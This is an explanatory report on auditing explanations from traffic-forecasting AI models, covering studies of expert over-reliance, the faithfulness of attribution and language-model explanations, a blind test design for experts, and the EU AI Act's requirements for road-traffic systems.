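Experts may accept any explanation that fits their expectations, which is the case against relying on them. An engineer who knows that queues spread upstream will find an explanation that highlights a downstream detector convincing, whether or not the model used that detector. ITEA's *EXPLAIN Guidebook*, written for process industries, warns that operators often don't distinguish an AI model from the explanation of it. It also advises designers to fit explanations to users' mental models. Doing so probably makes explanations easier to use, but it also makes wrong ones harder to spot.

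Controlled studies in other fields mostly support the second position. They measure whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes from simply following the AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong. Teams were no more accurate with explanations than with only the AI's answer and its confidence.

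Professional experience protects people only a little against wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong answer without giving reasons, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online recruits 76% of the time. When the AI gave written reasoning as its only explanation, the two groups no longer differed significantly. This is a warning for anyone who plans to give operators explanations in words, though it doesn't prove that the two groups were equally easy to mislead.

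*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested retired police officers and lay people on a system for predicting crime. Explanations that combined text and pictures increased the officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), adding text or visual explanations produced only small, statistically insignificant improvements in how well people matched their reliance to whether the AI was correct, and they still tended to follow wrong advice.

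None of these studies tested traffic engineers with an attribution map, and experts have more to check in a physical system than in a crime forecast. Still, an auditor should give little weight to experts' general approval and much more to a specific objection, because someone can investigate it. If an operator says that a ramp was closed that morning, the auditor can check the roadworks log.

### Stories about causes

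Explanations in words deserve particular care because they read like accounts of what happened on the road. One open-source system produces such explanations for speed forecasts on METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, for readers without technical training. It works in four steps:

1. It groups the forecasts into events, such as severe congestion on one stretch of freeway.
2. It uses traffic laws to discard input readings that could not plausibly be related to the event.
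3. It searches the remaining readings for a small set that supports the forecast.
4. It groups these readings into earlier events and inserts them into sentence templates.

The second step can hide a spurious link. If the predictor relied on detector C on the other freeway, the system would probably discard C, and an expert could approve an explanation that left out the fault.

The system does well on the usual faithfulness scores for METR-LA. It selects 37 of 2,484 readings, about 1.5%. Keeping only those readings changes the forecast by 1.84 on average, while removing them changes it by 10.6. In severe congestion on PEMS-BAY, the gap is much smaller, with changes of 12.5 for keeping and 17.2 for removing. The selected readings are therefore a poor substitute for the full input in severe congestion, when people most want an explanation.

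The sentences also go further than the scores can support. One example explains a forecast of severe congestion on the San Diego Freeway between 7:45 and 8:40, at an average of 24 km/h. The text attributes the congestion to a series of earlier events, beginning with free-flowing traffic nearby at 108 km/h and ending with a slowdown on the Ventura Freeway. In the middle of the list is the fact that the same stretch had already averaged about 20 km/h for the previous hour. A traffic engineer would probably put that first and might need nothing else. (The text also gives the day as a Wednesday, which is wrong whether one reads the date, 04/06/2012, as April or June.)

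The phrase "This occurred because of" makes a causal claim about the road, but the event had not happened when the predictor forecast it. The predictor's mean absolute error on METR-LA is 12.2 in severe congestion and 1.96 in free flow, with errors averaging 65% and 3% of the measured speed. Some of the most dramatic stories will therefore explain forecast congestion that turns out very differently.

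### Explanations written by language models

In the 2024 paper *Towards Explainable Traffic Flow Prediction with Large Language Models*, a language model writes both the forecast and the explanation. It receives twelve hourly flows from one sensor, along with the date, the weather and a description of the area. At first, its explanations often didn't match its forecasts. The researchers attributed this to the training, which had scored only the forecasts. They solved the problem by adding to the prompt two or three examples that ChatGPT had written when given the correct flows.

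These examples trained the model to write text that agreed with its numbers, but couldn't train it to describe how it had produced them, because ChatGPT had no information about that process. The model also receives no readings from other sensors, so its forecast cannot depend on a queue measured at the next junction.

One of its explanations credits sunny weather with attracting day travellers on a Sunday. Anyone with access to the model could test this by changing "sunny" to "rainy" in the prompt. When the researchers made similar changes to study hypothetical events, adding a nearby accident lowered one forecast from 530 vehicles to 430, and adding a sandstorm lowered another from 532 to 352. The forecasts respond to changes in the prompt, so the reasons given in the explanations are testable.

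In *FedLLM*, Kaur, Sehra and Ebrahimi (2026) trained a model on explanations as well as forecasts. A fixed set of rules generated the training explanations from the observed data, so the model learned to imitate text about the traffic, not about its own computation. They also adjusted some of the target flows, for example where a flat forecast would have contradicted a recent trend. Some of the agreement between the forecasts and the trends in the explanations therefore comes from how the training data was prepared.

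Their sample output shows what an expert could and could not find. At 4:15 on a Wednesday morning, a sensor on State Route 55 in California had just counted 47 vehicles in 15 minutes, and the model forecast 137 for an hour later. Its explanation attributed the rise to the start of the morning commute and cited similar behaviour at three neighbouring sensors. But one of those sensors had recorded 0, 23, 111 and 0 vehicles in the past hour, and a traffic engineer would suspect that its detector was faulty.

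The text also describes the traffic as free-flowing in one place and moderately congested in another. The congestion figure is a long-term statistic for that sensor, copied from the prompt. The text gives the coefficient of variation, which measures how much the readings fluctuate relative to their average, as both 0.01 and 0.11. The twelve readings in the prompt give 0.11.

Finding these mistakes would improve the text and perhaps the data, but would not show what the forecast depended on. The prompt includes the sensor's average flow for every hour of the day, and the model might have used little else. An auditor could test this by changing those averages while leaving the recent readings alone, then doing the reverse.

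*CrossTrafficLLM* (Du, Shao and colleagues, 2026) forecasts traffic and also lists abnormal events such as road closures, construction and accidents. An operator can check this list against the incident log, which makes it easier to judge than an explanation of causes. But a correct list doesn't show that any of the events affected the forecast. Earlier event reports are among the model's inputs, so an auditor could test this by deleting one report and seeing whether the forecast changes.

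The models in the first two studies write the forecast before the explanation, so the explanation can't have helped to produce the numbers, though it could still describe them correctly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes measuring an explanation's faithfulness by how much it helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. The paper found that language models' explanations of their own answers do help. This gives traffic researchers good reason to run the test on their own models, though they shouldn't assume the same result.

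### A blind test for experts

An auditor could measure how well experts detect bad models by hiding which model each explanation came from. The test needs a predictor that has passed the earlier checks, a copy with random weights, and a copy trained on data with a planted shortcut. The auditor explains all three with the same method on the same traffic episodes and displays the results identically. The experts see the traffic readings and the explanation but not the forecast, because the random model's forecasts would give it away.

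In the first round, the expert has to say whether each of 20 explanations comes from the sound model or the random one. In the second round, the choice is between the sound model and the one with the shortcut. The rounds should be scored separately because an expert who spots every random explanation but no shortcuts could still get a respectable combined score. A coin toss should decide the source of each explanation, because experts who knew that exactly ten were sound could use their earlier answers to help with the later ones.

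For an expert who guesses, the chance of at least $c$ correct answers out of 20 is

$$P(X \geq c) = \sum_{k=c}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20}.$$

| Correct answers | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|
| 13 | 13.2% |
| 14 | 5.8% |
| 15 | 2.1% |
| 16 | 0.6% |

At the usual 5% threshold, an expert needs 15 correct answers out of 20. Someone who is right 75% of the time in the long run would reach that score in only 62% of tests. Testing several experts increases the chance that someone passes by luck. If five experts all guess, there is a 10% chance that at least one gets 15 or more. It is better to give each expert different items and combine the results, which lowers the requirement to 59 correct answers out of 100.

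Random explanations may be harder to recognise than expected, because a graph network tends to credit nearby detectors even before training. The shortcut should also be planted in two different places. A signal planted in a detector on another freeway tests whether experts notice that the detector is impossibly far away, which a formula could also check. A signal planted in the next detector downstream is a harder test, because the explanation will look right. If experts miss that shortcut, their approval is no evidence that a model is free of plausible-looking shortcuts.

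The second task is to predict the model's next large error, say more than 10 mph. Experts now see the forecast and the readings, with an explanation for only half of the episodes. The auditor should choose only congested episodes, half with large errors and half with small ones. Otherwise, experts could score well by expecting large errors in jams, as the METR-LA figures of 12.2 and 1.96 suggest.

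The difference between experts' scores with and without explanations matters most, and measuring it takes many judgements. If explanations raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, the auditor would need about 325 judgements in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Two engineers could not make that many in a two-hour interview, but seventeen experts could by judging 40 episodes each.

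The auditor can add the test from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by asking experts how the forecast would change if, say, the queue at the next junction cleared. The auditor then finds the correct answer by running the model on the changed readings. Experts should also write down the reason for every answer. If an answer is wrong but the reason is good, for example that a detector always misreads in heavy rain, the reason may reveal a fault that the auditor didn't plant.

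### What the EU AI Act requires

European law does not require a test like this. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. A safety component is one that has a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. For critical infrastructure, the Act's introductory text narrows the definition to systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's safety but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function.

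The Act does not mention traffic forecasting by name, so whether a predictor counts as a safety component depends on how a road authority uses it. A forecast of journey times on a public website is almost certainly not a safety component. A predictor that automatically lowers speed limits before a queue forms, to prevent rear-end collisions, probably is one. Ramp metering is less clear, because its main purpose is usually to keep traffic moving.

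Providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The design must also let the people overseeing a system understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. The Act does not prescribe an explanation method or require proof that an explanation is faithful. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but the right does not cover systems in the critical infrastructure category, which includes road traffic.

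These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the category that includes road traffic.
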